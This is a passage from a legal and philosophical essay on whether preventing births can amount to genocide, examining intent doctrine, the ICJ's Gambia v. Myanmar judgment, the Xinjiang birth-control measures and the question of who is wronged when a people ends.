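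Ambos agrees with Greenawalt that the word "intent" leaves the question open, but objects that choosing victims by their group and knowing the harm amounts only to persecution, which is already a crime against humanity. As a compromise, he would require foot soldiers only to know that they are taking part in a genocidal campaign, but would require leaders and organisers such as Eichmann to share its purpose. Ambos also distinguishes destruction as a means from destruction as an unwelcome side effect. If a leader destroys a people in order to occupy its territory, he intends the destruction because it is part of his plan, even though he wants the territory more. That may be an answer to the Paraguayan minister, if clearing the land required getting rid of the Aché. Greenawalt anticipated this reply and thought the distinction too blurry to settle such cases.

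Ambos also argues that nobody can *know* that a group will be destroyed in the future, and that a perpetrator can only hope for it or desire it. This argument is less convincing when it comes to births. Someone who has permanently sterilised all the women of an isolated people knows that it will die out, whereas a soldier in a war cannot know whether his enemies will.

Scholars disagree about whether genocide requires a purpose to destroy the group. The Swiss lawyer Hans Vest would accept practical certainty about the consequences of the whole campaign, and Alicia Gil Gil and Otto Triffterer would in some circumstances accept even less. Schabas defended the purpose view in 2000 but had moved to the knowledge view by 2009. Courts have mostly required purpose, at least for those who commit genocide rather than assist it, so the purpose view remains the safer statement of the law.

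The difference would matter in a case of AI-driven depopulation. A company might sell AI companions for profit, foreseeing that they will lead a people to stop having children. No court has considered such a case, but on the purpose view the company would lack specific intent. It would probably escape liability on Greenawalt's view too, unless it had singled out that people and used coercive methods.

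### Because of membership in the group

In July 2004, the Rwanda tribunal's appeal judges explained the words "as such" in Article II when they decided the case of Eliézer Niyitegeka, minister of information in the government in power during the genocide. They held that perpetrators must act against victims because the victims belong to the protected group, but this need not be their only reason, so a killer who also wants his victim's farm can still commit genocide.

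Suppose a country limits births among all families below a certain income, and most of those families belong to one minority. If officials chose the threshold to limit births in that minority, they targeted its members because of their membership. If they would have chosen the same threshold anyway, they did not target them for that reason, however uneven the result.

The International Law Commission interpreted the words more strictly in its 1996 commentary. The perpetrator must intend to destroy the group as a separate and distinct entity, "not merely some individuals because of their membership". A health minister might forcibly sterilise women of a minority because he thinks they make bad mothers. He has chosen them because they belong to the minority, so he meets the condition in the Niyitegeka judgment. But if he has no view about whether the minority should survive, he lacks the intent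 to destroy it.

### A substantial part, and the men of Srebrenica

In *Prosecutor v. Radislav Krstic* (2004), the Yugoslavia tribunal's appeals judges held that intent to destroy a group "in part" means intent to destroy a substantial part, one large or important enough for its loss to affect the group as a whole. Otherwise, the murder of two people for their religion could be genocide. The judges first considered the part's size, both absolute and relative to the whole group. They also considered whether the part was emblematic of the group or essential to its survival, and how far the perpetrators' power extended, because people can plan to destroy only what they can reach.

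By these criteria, the roughly 40,000 Muslims of Srebrenica were a substantial part of the Bosnian Muslims, though only a small percentage of them. The town had strategic importance, and the United Nations had publicly promised to protect it, so its fall would show all Bosnian Muslims how defenceless they were.

The Bosnian Serb forces had killed the men and boys but had transported the women, young children and elderly to Muslim-held territory. Krstić's lawyers argued that an army that intended to destroy a community would not have let most of it go. The judges replied partly by considering the children the community would no longer have. The dead were about a fifth of the population, in a patriarchal society. Because most of them were officially listed as missing, their wives could not remarry and have more children. The killings therefore had "severe procreative implications" and might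 lead to the community's extinction. Removing the women and children ended any remaining chance that the community could re-form in Srebrenica.

The charge was killing, and the judges used the effect on reproduction as evidence of the killers' intent, without applying the clause on births. The trial judges had found that the commanders knew of this effect when they decided on the massacre, and the appeal judges held that this knowledge supported inferring an intent to destroy the community. So knowledge can count heavily as evidence even for judges who require purpose. The appeal judges added that perpetrators need not choose the most efficient method of destruction, and that killing the women as well would have been harder to hide.

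*Srebrenica as Genocide*, a law journal note on the trial judgment, objects that the trial judges left out the killers' motives, such as removing a military threat, and stretched the terms of the definition of genocide. The appeal judges answered the point about the military threat by noting that the victims included boys, elderly men and some people with severe disabilities. The objection about stretching the definition is harder to dismiss. Many of the women whom the army expelled could have children elsewhere, and those children would be Bosnian Muslims. But the women could no longer continue the community of Srebrenica, which sounds more like the destruction of a society than of its members' capacity to have children.

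Yet the judges maintained that only physical or biological destruction counts. Deen-Racsmány (2026), in *The Gambia versus Myanmar and the nature of genocidal "Intent to Destroy"*, points out that Article II contains no such limit. She argues that the tribunals took it from the drafting history without first interpreting the treaty's words, and that the ICJ copied the tribunals. On her reading, an intent to destroy a people's social life could be genocidal, though genocide would still require one of the five acts. A state that forcibly reduced a people's births until their villages emptied and their scattered members lost touch might be guilty even if it expected their families to continue.

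### A group of one million

When women in a group have 2.1 children on average, each generation roughly replaces the last. If a government forces that average down to 1.05 and keeps it there, each new generation will be about half the size of the one before, even if no one dies early.

To see how fast the group shrinks, suppose that everyone lives to exactly 80, women have their children at 30, and nobody joins or leaves the group. The group starts with 12,500 births and 12,500 deaths a year. Births fall at once to 6,250 a year, because the number of potential mothers is unchanged but each has half as many children. Births stay at that level for thirty years, until the smaller generation begins having children and they halve again to 3,125. The table compares this with a complete stop to births.

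| Years after the change | Population if births per woman are halved | Population if all births stop |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 30 | 812,500 | 625,000 |
| 60 | 531,000 | 250,000 |
| 80 | 312,500 | 0 |
| 100 | 211,000 | 0 |
| 200 | 20,000 | 0 |

Under halved fertility, the group shrinks slowly at first, because most of the people alive in the early decades were born before the policy. After a century, about a fifth of the group remains. The group takes roughly 330 years to fall to a thousand people, and until it dies out it could recover if the government relented and people wanted more children.

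If all births stop, the group is gone in about a century, allowing for a few people who live past 80. After fifty years it still has 375,000 members, but the youngest woman is 50, so the group has almost no natural means of recovery.

### When missing births destroy part of a group

A complete and permanent stop to births is the simpler case. It is hard to imagine a government that understands the consequences wanting this for a group without wanting the group to end, or at least accepting its end as part of the plan. A two-year ban during an epidemic would be different, because the officials expect births to resume.

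The halved birth rate is a harder case, and there is a good argument that it destroys nothing. People who are never born were never members of the group, so the government cannot have destroyed them as part of it. All the members live out their lives, and the group continues for centuries. Besides, if a large shortfall in births counted as destroying part of the group, then anyone who intended the shortfall would automatically intend the destruction, and India's sterilisation campaign would be genocide after all.

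On the other side, Article II lists preventing births as one way to commit genocide, and the courts accept that biological destruction counts. This would make little sense if only the loss of living people could destroy a group. Everyone alive today will be dead in a little over a century, so a people lasts only because new members replace those who die. Murdering 789,000 members of the imagined group would obviously destroy part of it. A government that plans to reduce the group to the same size by preventing births for a century is planning a similar future for it, though without killing anyone.

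Whether a particular part of the group is destroyed depends on how the government brings the average down to 1.05. Suppose it sterilises all the young women of the northern province, where half the group lives, and leaves the south alone. Then an identifiable part of the group, made up of living people, will come to an end. That part is plainly substantial, and a court could call this destruction without treating the unborn as members. If the government instead limits every couple to about one child, no particular part ends. The natural charge would then be that the government intends to destroy the *whole* group slowly, and the prosecutor would have to show that it intends the decline to continue until the group can no longer sustain itself.

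The hardest case is a government that applies an equal limit to everyone and wants to stop when the group is too small to matter politically, say at 100,000 people. No court has decided such a case. Treating it as lawful would reward the perpetrator for spreading the harm evenly, but treating every planned reduction as partial destruction would merge the two intents again. Greenawalt's proposed threshold, a very serious threat to the survival of the group or a defined segment of it, seems a sensible middle course, even for someone who thinks the perpetrator must aim for that result. It would exclude India's campaign, since the country's population kept growing throughout. Whether it would cover a reduction to 100,000 depends on how secure the remaining group would be and whether the government meant to let it recover.

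## Two cases compared: the Rohingya and the Uyghurs

Myanmar and China have both limited births among a mostly Muslim minority. In Myanmar, soldiers also massacred the minority, the Rohingya, and in November 2026 the International Court of Justice found that the country had committed genocide. In the Chinese region of Xinjiang, nobody has shown mass killings by the authorities, so the charge that China is committing genocide against the Uyghurs rests mainly on the fall in their births. The two cases are the best available test of how far the prevention of births alone can support a charge of genocide.

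### The massacres of 2017 and the case in The Hague

Before August 2017, about 815,000 Rohingya lived in the north of Rakhine State, in western Myanmar. The authorities treated them as foreigners and restricted their citizenship, movements, marriages, and access to food and health care. On 25 August 2017, a Rohingya insurgent group, the Arakan Rohingya Salvation Army, attacked at least 30 security posts, and the army began what it called clearance operations the same day. According to WGCU's *The U.N.'s top court rules Myanmar committed genocide against the Rohingya* (2026), the International Court of Justice found that all or parts of 392 villages had burned. It accepted an estimate of at least 10,000 deaths. More than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh.

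Gambia, a West African state, sued Myanmar at the International Court of Justice under the Genocide Convention in November 2019. Myanmar objected that Gambia had no ties to the Rohingya. Human Rights Watch's *World Court Rejects Myanmar Objections to Genocide Case* (2022) reports that the Court rejected this objection in 2022 because all parties to the Convention have a common interest in preventing and punishing genocide. After hearings in January 2026, the Court held on 19 November, by nine votes to six, that Myanmar had committed genocide. It had never before held a state responsible for committing the crime.

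### Three acts proved and one not

The Court found that three of the five genocidal acts had taken place. Myanmar's security forces had intentionally killed Rohingya on a large scale and caused serious bodily and mental harm, including by raping at least 1,834 people. Myanmar had also imposed measures intended to prevent births. Gambia did not allege the transfer of children. It did allege that Myanmar had inflicted living conditions calculated to destroy the group physically, but, as Hindustan Times' *From a word coined in 1944 to ICJ's Rohingya ruling* explains, the evidence about restrictions on the Rohingya's daily lives did not "conclusively establish" this.

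The Rohingya had lived for years under rules that kept them poor and cut them off from doctors, but the Court would not conclude that Myanmar had calculated those conditions to destroy them. This matters for Xinjiang because it suggests that slow administrative pressure is hard to prove as genocide, even against a state that went on to commit massacres.

The Court was less demanding about numbers. Aceris Law's *ICJ Finds Myanmar Responsible For Rohingya Genocide* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the acts other than destructive living conditions require no minimum number of victims. A measure against births can therefore count as one of these acts even if it affects few women, although its scale will still matter when the Court considers intent.

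### The order of 2005 and the violence of 2017

The Court relied on two very different kinds of measure against births. One was a 2005 regional order that restricted Rohingya marriages and births. The human rights group Fortify Rights had published parts of it in *Policies of Persecution* (2014). Rohingya couples in northern Rakhine already needed official permission to marry, and the order required those who obtained it to limit how many children they had, with the stated aim of ensuring enough food and shelter. In practice, officials set the limit at two. Couples who exceeded it risked prison, and some women had unsafe abortions. The neighbouring Buddhist population faced no such limit.

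The other kind was the violence of the clearance operations. According to The National's *Top UN court rules Myanmar 'has committed' genocide against Rohingya* (2026), the judges said that state forces had aimed to stop children being born by separating men from women, killing the men of several villages and murdering infants. Soldiers took the men aside to execute them, unlike in the segregation of the sexes that Poland's delegate described in 1948. Killing an infant does not prevent a birth, and it already counts as killing a member of the group. These murders seem more useful as evidence of what the soldiers wanted than as measures to prevent births. *International Court of Justice's judgment on Myanmar's genocide of Rohingya people* (deHahn, 2026) quotes the Court's conclusion that the security forces "acted with the intent to prevent births among" the Rohingya.

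Sexual violence was central to this finding, and the Court seems to have broadened its view of when rape counts as a measure to prevent births. In Croatia's case against Serbia, it had accepted rape as such a measure only if the rape affected the group's *capacity* to procreate, which left it unclear whether trauma was enough. Davar's *בית הדין הבינלאומי לצדק בהאג*, an Israeli news report in Hebrew, reports that the Court's president said the sexual violence was meant to harm, physically and mentally, the population's *will* and ability to reproduce. If the translation is accurate, the Court has come close to the Akayesu judgment, which held that rape can be a measure to prevent births when the victim afterwards refuses to have children. Navi Pillay, one of the three judges in Akayesu, sat in the Myanmar case as Gambia's chosen judge and voted with the majority.

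Gambia did not have to prove that the Rohingya birth rate had fallen. Schabas took the view in 2000 that such proof is unnecessary, and the ICJ has now adopted it. This view fits the wording of the clause, which concerns what a measure is intended to do. It also spares claimants from having to prove a decline, which would often be impossible because a state that persecutes a minority may refuse to count it. Myanmar's 2014 census, for example, left out people who called themselves Rohingya.

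The judgment does not show that the 2005 order was already genocide when officials issued it. The Court inferred the specific intent to destroy the Rohingya mainly from what the army did twelve years later. Someone who had brought a case in 2006, based mainly on the order, would have faced an official explanation about food and shelter and had no massacre to cite as evidence against it.

### Destroying a group without killing its members

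Deen-Racsmány noted before the judgment that Gambia and Myanmar agreed that genocidal intent must aim at the physical or biological destruction of the group. The Court also took this view, holding that "destroy" refers to "the physical or biological destruction of the group" and does not cover the destruction of its culture. According to Aceris Law, however, the Court accepted that a group can be destroyed even if its members are not killed, biologically destroyed or physically injured. Its examples were serious mental harm and the forcible transfer of children.

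These statements are consistent because the first is about the group and the second is about its members. If a state sterilises every woman of a people, the policy kills none of them, but the people still comes to a biological end. The births clause therefore satisfies both statements.

The transfer of children is harder to classify as biological destruction. A child whom officials hand over to another people stays alive and may later have children, but the first people loses a member. It counts as such only if one thinks of reproduction as the replacement of members, as the Akayesu judges did when they counted forced pregnancy as preventing a birth within the group. Mental harm is even harder to classify this way, since traumatised people often go on to have families. Perhaps the Court meant only that mental harm can contribute to a group's end along with other acts. Marko Milanovic, writing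 on EJIL: Talk!, concludes that the Court did not interpret genocidal intent differently from earlier cases, although he sees "a bit of interpretative loosening".

### How the majority inferred intent

The Court had no order or speech in which Myanmar's leaders declared an intent to destroy the Rohingya, so it considered a wide range of facts together. Akin's *ICJ Renders Historic Judgment In The Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026) lists these facts as long-standing discrimination, hate speech sponsored by the military, earlier operations, forced displacement, the targeting of Rohingya villages while neighbouring ones were left untouched, the resettlement of the emptied land, sexual violence, attacks on children, and the scale and systematic nature of the conduct. Acts that are not themselves genocidal, such as expelling people from their homes, could still help to show the purpose of the killings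 and rapes.

The Court put the sexual violence and the attacks on children in a separate category of acts that violated the foundations of the group. O'Brien (2026), in *Sexual and Gender-Based Violence in The Gambia v. Myanmar*, welcomes this because it brings the Court closer to what feminist scholars of genocide have long argued. On her reading, the Court treated rape, reproductive violence and decades of discriminatory policy as integral to the destruction. The harm to reproduction therefore counted both as a genocidal act and as evidence of the aim behind the other acts.

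Most Rohingya survived. Ten thousand deaths are about 1.2 per cent of the 815,000 people who had lived in northern Rakhine. Myanmar argued that it could have killed far more if it had wanted to destroy them. The Court rejected this argument, much as the appeal judges in the Krstić case had held that perpetrators need not choose the most efficient method. It held that the 815,000 were numerous enough to be a substantial part of the Rohingya, and that Myanmar had aimed to destroy that part.

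The Court then considered Myanmar's other explanations. Fighting insurgents could not explain the execution of villagers, the rapes or the killing of babies. Expulsion also fell short, though it seemed a better explanation because most of the population did end up across the border. The Court found no plan to transfer or evacuate anybody and, according to Prospect, pointed out that the security forces had fired on groups of fleeing Rohingya and had sunk or overturned their boats. Punishment did not explain the methods either, which "went well beyond what would be required to punish the population". None of these aims explained all the evidence by itself, and genocidal intent could exist alongside any of them.

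Myanmar's conduct made the inference easier. Akin reports that the Court allowed itself "more liberal recourse to inferences of fact" because Myanmar had denied access to UN investigators and failed to properly investigate matters that only it could know about. In the majority's view, this did not shift the burden of proof to Myanmar.

### Why six judges dissented

The six judges who voted against the finding of genocide accepted that the army had committed serious human rights violations. In a joint dissent, they also accepted the pattern of conduct and the figure of 815,000. But they thought the same evidence could point to collective punishment, inflicted mainly "to intimidate and thereby deter". If that reading was reasonable, genocidal intent was not the *only* reasonable inference, and the claim failed. They also objected that the majority had in effect made Myanmar disprove genocide,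 and had used a mass of background material to make up for gaps in the proof.

The objection has some force. An army may kill infants and burn villages to terrify a population, so "more than punishment required" does not settle the matter. Milanovic thinks that the majority kept the strict test but assessed the evidence much more flexibly than the Court had before, and that the dissenters were partly right to say so. He still regards the majority's approach as legitimate on the whole. Cohen and Shany (2026), in *Gambia v. Myanmar*, are more worried, arguing that the new approach makes it hard to tell genocide from ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity, and that blurring them will not necessarily strengthen the Convention.

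Prospect makes the opposite complaint, that no circumstantial evidence could ever meet the dissenters' standard. That seems too strong. An official plan for the extinction of the Rohingya would have met that standard, and a longer campaign that killed a large majority of them might have too. But few governments leave such plans behind, and a court should not wait for a majority to die.

The birth restrictions slightly weaken the dissenters' alternative, because the 2005 order came more than a decade before the insurgents attacked and so could not have been punishment for those attacks. The order is evidence that officials already wanted fewer Rohingya, but it does not show that they wanted none, since a government that regards a minority as a burden may be content to keep it small.

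### The fall in births in Xinjiang

Xinjiang, in the far north-west of China, is home to more than 11 million Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim Turkic people. After a series of attacks by Uyghur militants, the authorities began in 2017 to detain Uyghurs and other Muslims in what they called vocational training centres. Outside estimates put the number of detainees at a million or more. Officials also tightened control over births. Regional rules had long allowed minority couples more children than Han Chinese couples, and local officials had often overlooked births above the limit. In July 2017 the region raised the Han limit to match the minority one, allowing every couple two children in towns and three in the countryside, and began to enforce the limit strictly.

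Xinjiang's birth rate fell by nearly half, from 15.88 per thousand people in 2017 to 8.14 in 2019, according to the region's own statistics. China's national rate in 2019 was 10.48. The fall was steepest where Uyghurs are most concentrated. In *Family De-planning* (2021), Nathan Ruser and James Leibold of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute calculated that birth rates fell by an average of 56.5 per cent between 2017 and 2018 in counties where minorities make up at least 90 per cent of the population. The Associated Press reported in June 2020 that birth rates in Hotan and Kashgar, two mostly Uyghur areas in the south, fell by more than 60 per cent between 2015 and 2018.

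Much of the public argument has been about contraceptive coils. Adrian Zenz, a German researcher at the Victims of Communism Memorial Foundation in Washington, wrote in *Sterilizations, IUDs, and Mandatory Birth Control* (2020) that 80 per cent of all coils added in China in 2018 were in Xinjiang, which has less than 2 per cent of the country's population. Chinese officials replied that the true figure was 8.7 per cent and accused him of making things up. Both numbers come from the same official statistics for 2018:

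| | Coils inserted | Coils removed | Net increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xinjiang | 328,000 | 89,000 | 239,000 |
| All China | 3,774,000 | 3,474,000 | 300,000 |
| Xinjiang's share | 8.7% | 2.6% | 80% |

Zenz subtracted coil removals from insertions. In the rest of China, where the one-child policy had ended in 2016, about as many women had a coil removed as had one inserted, so the national net increase was small and Xinjiang accounted for four fifths of it. His figure is correct, but a reader could easily take it to mean that four fifths of the operations took place in Xinjiang. The official figure is also correct, and it still means that doctors in Xinjiang inserted coils at nearly five times the rate expected from the region's population.

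The UN human rights office's assessment of August 2022 put the sterilisation rate in Xinjiang in 2018 at 243 operations per 100,000 people, against about 32 in China as a whole. Zenz also found local plans for 2019 that set targets of sterilising about 14 per cent of married women of childbearing age in one southern county and 34 per cent in the city of Hotan. It is not clear how far officials met these targets. If they mainly sterilised women who already had two or three children, even the higher figure would mean smaller families rather than an end to births.

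Zenz has strong views about the Chinese Communist Party, and China has imposed sanctions on him. But anyone can check the yearbooks he used, and the Australian and UN work reached similar results. His forecasts deserve more caution. In a 2021 article, he estimated that the policies could prevent between 2.6 and 4.5 million births among minorities in southern Xinjiang by 2040, assuming the policies continue for two decades. Most of the published figures stop at 2019.

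### Whether the measures were imposed

China denies forcing anyone to use birth control and denies genocide. It points out that the law sets the same limit for every ethnic group and that the Uyghur population grew by about 16 per cent between the 2010 and 2020 censuses. That growth is real, but most of the decade came before the change of policy, and the population could have grown over the ten years even if growth collapsed in the last three. Officials could also enforce the same legal limit more strictly for some groups than for others.

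Officials have explained the fall in births by later marriage, economic development and the defeat of religious extremism. In January 2021 the Chinese embassy in Washington promoted an article that described Uyghur women as no longer "baby-making machines", and Twitter removed the post. Later marriage and rising incomes usually lower birth rates over a generation, so they could hardly halve them in two years. In 2020 the regional government told CNN that births had fallen because it had fully implemented its family planning policy, which is more plausible. The main dispute therefore now seems to be about how and why the state caused the fall, rather than whether it did.

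There is considerable evidence of force. The Associated Press found that, of 484 detainees on a leaked list from Karakax, a county in the south, 149 were there for having too many children, the most common reason given. Qelbinur Sidik, a teacher from the regional capital, said that officials made her have a contraceptive coil fitted at 47 and sterilised her at 50. The UN human rights office found "credible indications" that the authorities had enforced birth limits coercively since 2017. Even without the personal testimony, there is good reason to call these imposed measures, because detention for a third or fourth child is about as severe a penalty as a ban could carry.

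### The Uyghur Tribunal's reasoning

No international court is likely to examine this evidence soon. China's reservation to Article IX keeps the dispute out of the ICJ. The International Criminal Court's prosecutor said in December 2020 that there was no basis to proceed over crimes alleged to have taken place wholly inside China, because China has not joined the court. In October 2022 the UN Human Rights Council voted 19 to 17 against holding a debate on the UN assessment.

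The British barrister Geoffrey Nice, who had led the prosecution of the former Serbian president Slobodan Milošević, set up the Uyghur Tribunal in London in 2020 at the request of the World Uyghur Congress, an organisation of exiles. The tribunal was a private body with no legal authority. China refused to take part and imposed sanctions on it. Nice and his colleagues heard witnesses and experts in public and delivered their judgment on 9 December 2021.

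The Uyghur Tribunal concluded that China had committed crimes against humanity, including torture. It found no evidence of mass killing and did not treat the camps as genocide. It did find genocide, beyond reasonable doubt, but only under Article II(d). It held that the state had imposed sterilisations, coils and abortions to prevent births. Officials had adopted these measures under a long-term policy of "optimising" the population of southern Xinjiang, for which the tribunal held the country's top leaders responsible. The tribunal reasoned that the measures would make future generations of Uyghurs smaller than they would otherwise have been, and that this amounted to destroying the Uyghurs in part.

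The last step in the tribunal's reasoning is the weakest, because the tribunal counts people who will never be born as the part of the group that China intended to destroy. This merges the intent to prevent births with the specific intent to destroy the group. The tribunal could have avoided the problem by showing that officials meant the decline to continue until the Uyghurs could no longer sustain themselves, or that they meant to end Uyghur life in a particular area. The sterilisation targets in Hotan are slight evidence of such an intent, but they would need to show more than a limit on family size.

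The tribunal was probably right, though, that the policy was meant to change the make-up of the population. Zenz quotes a scholar at a university in Xinjiang who called for an end to Uyghur dominance in the south, and officials complained that too few Han lived there. Such remarks show that the authorities wanted the Uyghurs to be a smaller share of the population. A state can achieve that without destroying the group, by bringing in settlers or by holding a minority at its present size while others grow.

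An official of the region's religious affairs committee used much more violent language in August 2017, when he urged people to "break their lineage, break their roots". Human Rights Watch took the title of its 2021 report on Xinjiang from the phrase. The official was speaking of "two-faced people", the party's term for people it suspects of disloyalty, and he did not mention births, though the phrase sounds like a call to stop a people from reproducing. His words are evidence of hatred and carry some weight alongside other evidence, but they do not set out a plan for the population.

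### Lawyers who accept the facts but doubt the intent

On 19 January 2021, his last full day in office, US secretary of state Mike Pompeo declared that China was committing genocide. *Foreign Policy* reported the following month that lawyers in his own department had thought there was enough evidence of crimes against humanity but not of genocide. His successor, Antony Blinken, kept the declaration. In April 2021, Human Rights Watch reported that it had found crimes against humanity but had not documented genocidal intent, though it left open the possibility that someone else might.

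Schabas made the same point more sharply that month in an article with the economist Jeffrey Sachs. They accepted that there were credible charges of human rights abuses, but argued that the American government had offered no proof of genocide. Schabas had represented Myanmar before the ICJ in 2019, so he doubted specific intent in both cases. The Court has since disagreed with Myanmar about the Rohingya, but that does not refute his view on China, where the evidence of intent is of a different kind.

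Other lawyers think the evidence of genocide extends beyond the birth measures. In a January 2021 opinion for Uyghur organisations and a legal charity, the barrister Alison Macdonald and three colleagues argued that there was a credible case of genocide. They cited the birth measures, abuse in detention and the removal of children from their families. Their claim is weaker than the tribunal's, because a credible case requires much less evidence than proof beyond reasonable doubt. The UN human rights office said the treatment of Uyghurs might amount to crimes against humanity, but made no finding about genocide.

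China might have had other aims, which helps explain these doubts. It might have wanted to pacify a rebellious region, assimilate the Uyghurs into Chinese culture, or slow the growth of a population that officials thought too large and too poor. Forced sterilisation is compatible with all three aims, and none requires the Uyghurs to disappear as a biological group. Assimilation would destroy much of what makes them a people, but the Convention does not cover cultural genocide.

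### What remains without the massacres

The Myanmar judgment helps the case against China in some respects. A future court would not need proof that births had fallen, though there is plenty. It could consider the camps, the closure of mosques and the separation of families as context for the birth measures. It could find genocidal intent even if it accepted that the authorities also wanted security. And it could draw inferences more freely because China keeps investigators away from the evidence.

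The difficulty is that the majority relied almost entirely on acts of violence to rule out the innocent or less guilty explanations of counter-insurgency, expulsion and punishment: the execution of men and boys, the rape of women, and the drowning of people in boats. Without these acts, the Rohingya case consists of the 2005 order, the denial of citizenship, the limits on travel and medical care, and the hate speech. Even the nine judges probably would not have inferred an intent to destroy the group from this evidence. They declined to find that the living conditions were calculated to destroy the Rohingya, and the stated reason for the order had nothing to do with destruction. The six dissenters, who were not persuaded by 10,000 deaths, would surely have required more.

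The evidence of birth prevention is much stronger for Xinjiang, where it includes statistics, budgets and surgical targets, than for northern Rakhine, where it rests on a township order that was unevenly enforced. This gives the Uyghurs the better case on the act itself, but it does not show why the state prevented births. A plan to keep sterilising women after the Uyghur population had begun to shrink, or an order to exempt poor Han families in the same villages, would help show why. A court that had only the published figures would probably find crimes against humanity and might find that the genocidal act was complete, but would be unlikely to find genocide.

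This makes the law rather lopsided. Martin (2026) points out in *The Meaning of Genocide (Part I)* that the definition of genocide does not, in principle, require killing. In practice, killing has supplied most of the proof of intent. A government's purpose is easier to infer when it combines sterilisation with massacres than when it only sterilises, even if the sterilisation alone would end the group more completely. Lower births do have more innocent explanations than murdered infants, which is a good reason to require strong evidence when a government only prevents births. But such evidence is possible, since a complete and permanent ban on births within one people would have hardly any explanation other than an intent to destroy them.

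### Births alone before the courts

No official court appears to have found genocide on the prevention of births alone, though the unofficial Uyghur Tribunal did. In the Myanmar judgment, the Court found prevention of births together with killing and serious harm, and inferred one intent from all the evidence. In the closest precedent, the Jerusalem judges convicted Eichmann on a separate count of devising measures to prevent births among Jews, but they inferred his intent from his part in the murder of millions. The American tribunal that tried Greifelt in 1948 convicted him of war crimes and crimes against humanity, since genocide was not yet a separate crime, and the marriage decrees were only one part of a programme that included kidnapping children. In 2021, parliaments in Canada, the Netherlands and Britain passed motions describing the treatment of the Uyghurs as genocide, but they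 did not weigh evidence as a court would.

No official court has ruled that preventing births alone cannot be genocide. Bosnia and Croatia failed to prove to the ICJ that measures to prevent births had been imposed, and no claimant has yet proved a large programme of birth prevention without killings and then lost because nobody was killed. The drafting history and text of Article II both suggest that such a claimant could win.

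The 2024 claim in the *Journal of Genocide Research* that nobody had been charged with this act in an international court appears to be right about criminal charges against individuals. Eichmann was tried in a national court and Greifelt in an American military one, while the tribunals for Rwanda and Yugoslavia discussed the act without trying anyone for it. But states had accused one another of it well before 2024. Bosnia and Croatia both did so, and Gambia's application of November 2019, as quoted by Human Rights Watch, listed "imposing measures to prevent births" among Myanmar's acts. The 2026 judgment has not changed the position for individuals, since the ICJ cannot convict anyone. Prosecutors at the International Criminal Court allege crimes against humanity, not genocide, in their request for a warrant against the general who commanded Myanmar's army in 2017 and is now the country's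 president.

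## Who is wronged when a people ends for lack of births

The victims in Myanmar and Xinjiang are easy to identify. Soldiers raped women, doctors operated on women without their consent, and parents were imprisoned for having too many children. These injuries are so serious that it is hard to see whether anyone is also wronged because a people is ending, so it helps to imagine a case without them.

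Suppose an ethnic group of 10,000 lives in small communities spread across a large country, and the government wants the group to disappear. It secretly puts a drug into a food that only this group eats. Every member becomes permanently infertile without feeling anything, and lives in comfort to about 80. A prosecutor who could prove all this would have a good case for genocide, because the officials aimed to destroy the group and there is a strong argument that a secret measure counts as imposed.

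A people of this size and lifespan normally has about 125 births a year, so its members would soon notice if births stopped. Suppose, then, that the government publishes false figures and each community believes the others are still having children. Couples know they are childless but attribute it to bad luck. They don't know that their people is ending, or that anyone has caused it.

In a second case, a government gives the same drug to 10,000 strangers picked at random from around the world. Each stranger suffers what each member of the people suffered, but no people ends. Any wrong found only in the first case must have to do with the group.

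### The body and the chance of a child

The drug changes how people's bodies work without their permission. Practically everyone agrees that this wrongs them, and the law against enforced sterilisation assumes it. The drug wrongs people even if it causes no pain and they never notice any difference, as a woman who never wanted children might not. A doctor who examines an anaesthetised patient for his own amusement likewise wrongs her, even if she wakes up well and never hears of it, because he has used her body without her permission.

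The 10,000 strangers suffer the same wrong, so it cannot explain what is special about ending a people. Some measures against births also do not involve this wrong. The Rwanda tribunal's list of such measures includes bans on marriage, which do not interfere with anyone's body.

Most of the younger adults also wanted children and cannot have them. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the UN General Assembly adopted the day after the Genocide Convention, includes a right to found a family. Couples spend years trying, and their parents wait for grandchildren. They suffer even if they never discover what the government did. Discovering it would make them angry, though it might relieve those who had blamed themselves.

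Many childless people live very well, and someone who longed for a child at 30 may be glad at 60 of the life she had instead. That makes the harm smaller for some people, but it does not retroactively give the officials permission to make a decision that belonged to her.

Adoption shows that childlessness and the end of a people are separate matters. Suppose many of the couples adopt orphans from neighbouring peoples and raise them in the couples' language and religion. The couples become parents, and their traditions continue. The people survives if it counts anyone raised in its ways as a member. If it counts only descendants, it still ends, though far fewer of its members are lonely.

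### Living members who lose the future of their group

In *Genocide and Social Death* (2003), the American philosopher Claudia Card gave an influential account of what genocide adds to other crimes. She argued that people have "social vitality" through their relationships with contemporaries and with earlier and later generations. These relationships give them an identity, and with it much of the meaning of their lives. Social death is the loss of this vitality, and Card thought it central to the evil of genocide, even where the perpetrators also kill. Her account therefore allows for genocide without killing, and she mentioned forced sterilisation as an example.

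For Card, the victims of genocide are individuals, and talk of targeting groups is a convenient shorthand. In her view, genocide inflicts a distinctive kind of harm, which people suffer because they belong to a group and which laws against murder, rape or torture do not capture.

The drug does cause social death, but slowly and unevenly. For the first few decades the 10,000 still have their friends and festivals and speak their language every day, but they have no one younger to pass it on to. After sixty years only a quarter of them remain, none younger than 60. Twenty years later only a few very old people are left, and hardly anyone understands them. So those who were 70 when the officials acted die with their social world almost intact, while those who were babies lose nearly all of it. The last survivors must know that their people is ending, whatever the official statistics show, although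 they may still think the cause was natural.

Schott (2011), in *War Rape, Natality and Genocide*, finds both strengths and limitations in Card's concept. She sees the central harm of genocide as an assault on natality, the philosopher Hannah Arendt's term for the fact that people enter the world by birth and can begin something new in it. Schott was writing about rape and forced pregnancy in war, but the idea also applies well to the drug. Card stresses what a generation hands down, but children also question and change what they receive, so a people without children loses the ability to change as well as the ability to stay the same.

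The philosopher Larry May built on Card's account in a 2010 book on genocide, describing the distinctive harm as a loss of status and identity, which victims often feel as a severe psychological shock. In *Genocide*, a review of that book, Greenawalt (2011) objects that a nuclear attack could destroy a people before anyone had time to feel such a loss. If the attackers meant to destroy the people, it would be odd to deny that the attack was genocide. Greenawalt also doubts that this loss is important enough to justify a separate crime, since survivors will usually grieve more for their families and friends than for the wider group. May concedes that losing a relative would normally be more distressing.

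The secret drug raises a slower version of Greenawalt's first objection. A man who dies at 75, believing that the children in the next valley will keep up the festivals, has felt no loss of identity, so if the harm must be felt, he has not suffered it. But Card did not think the harm had to be felt. She held that people have vital interests that reach across generations and can outlive them. She also counted lies about vital matters among the ways perpetrators humiliate their victims.

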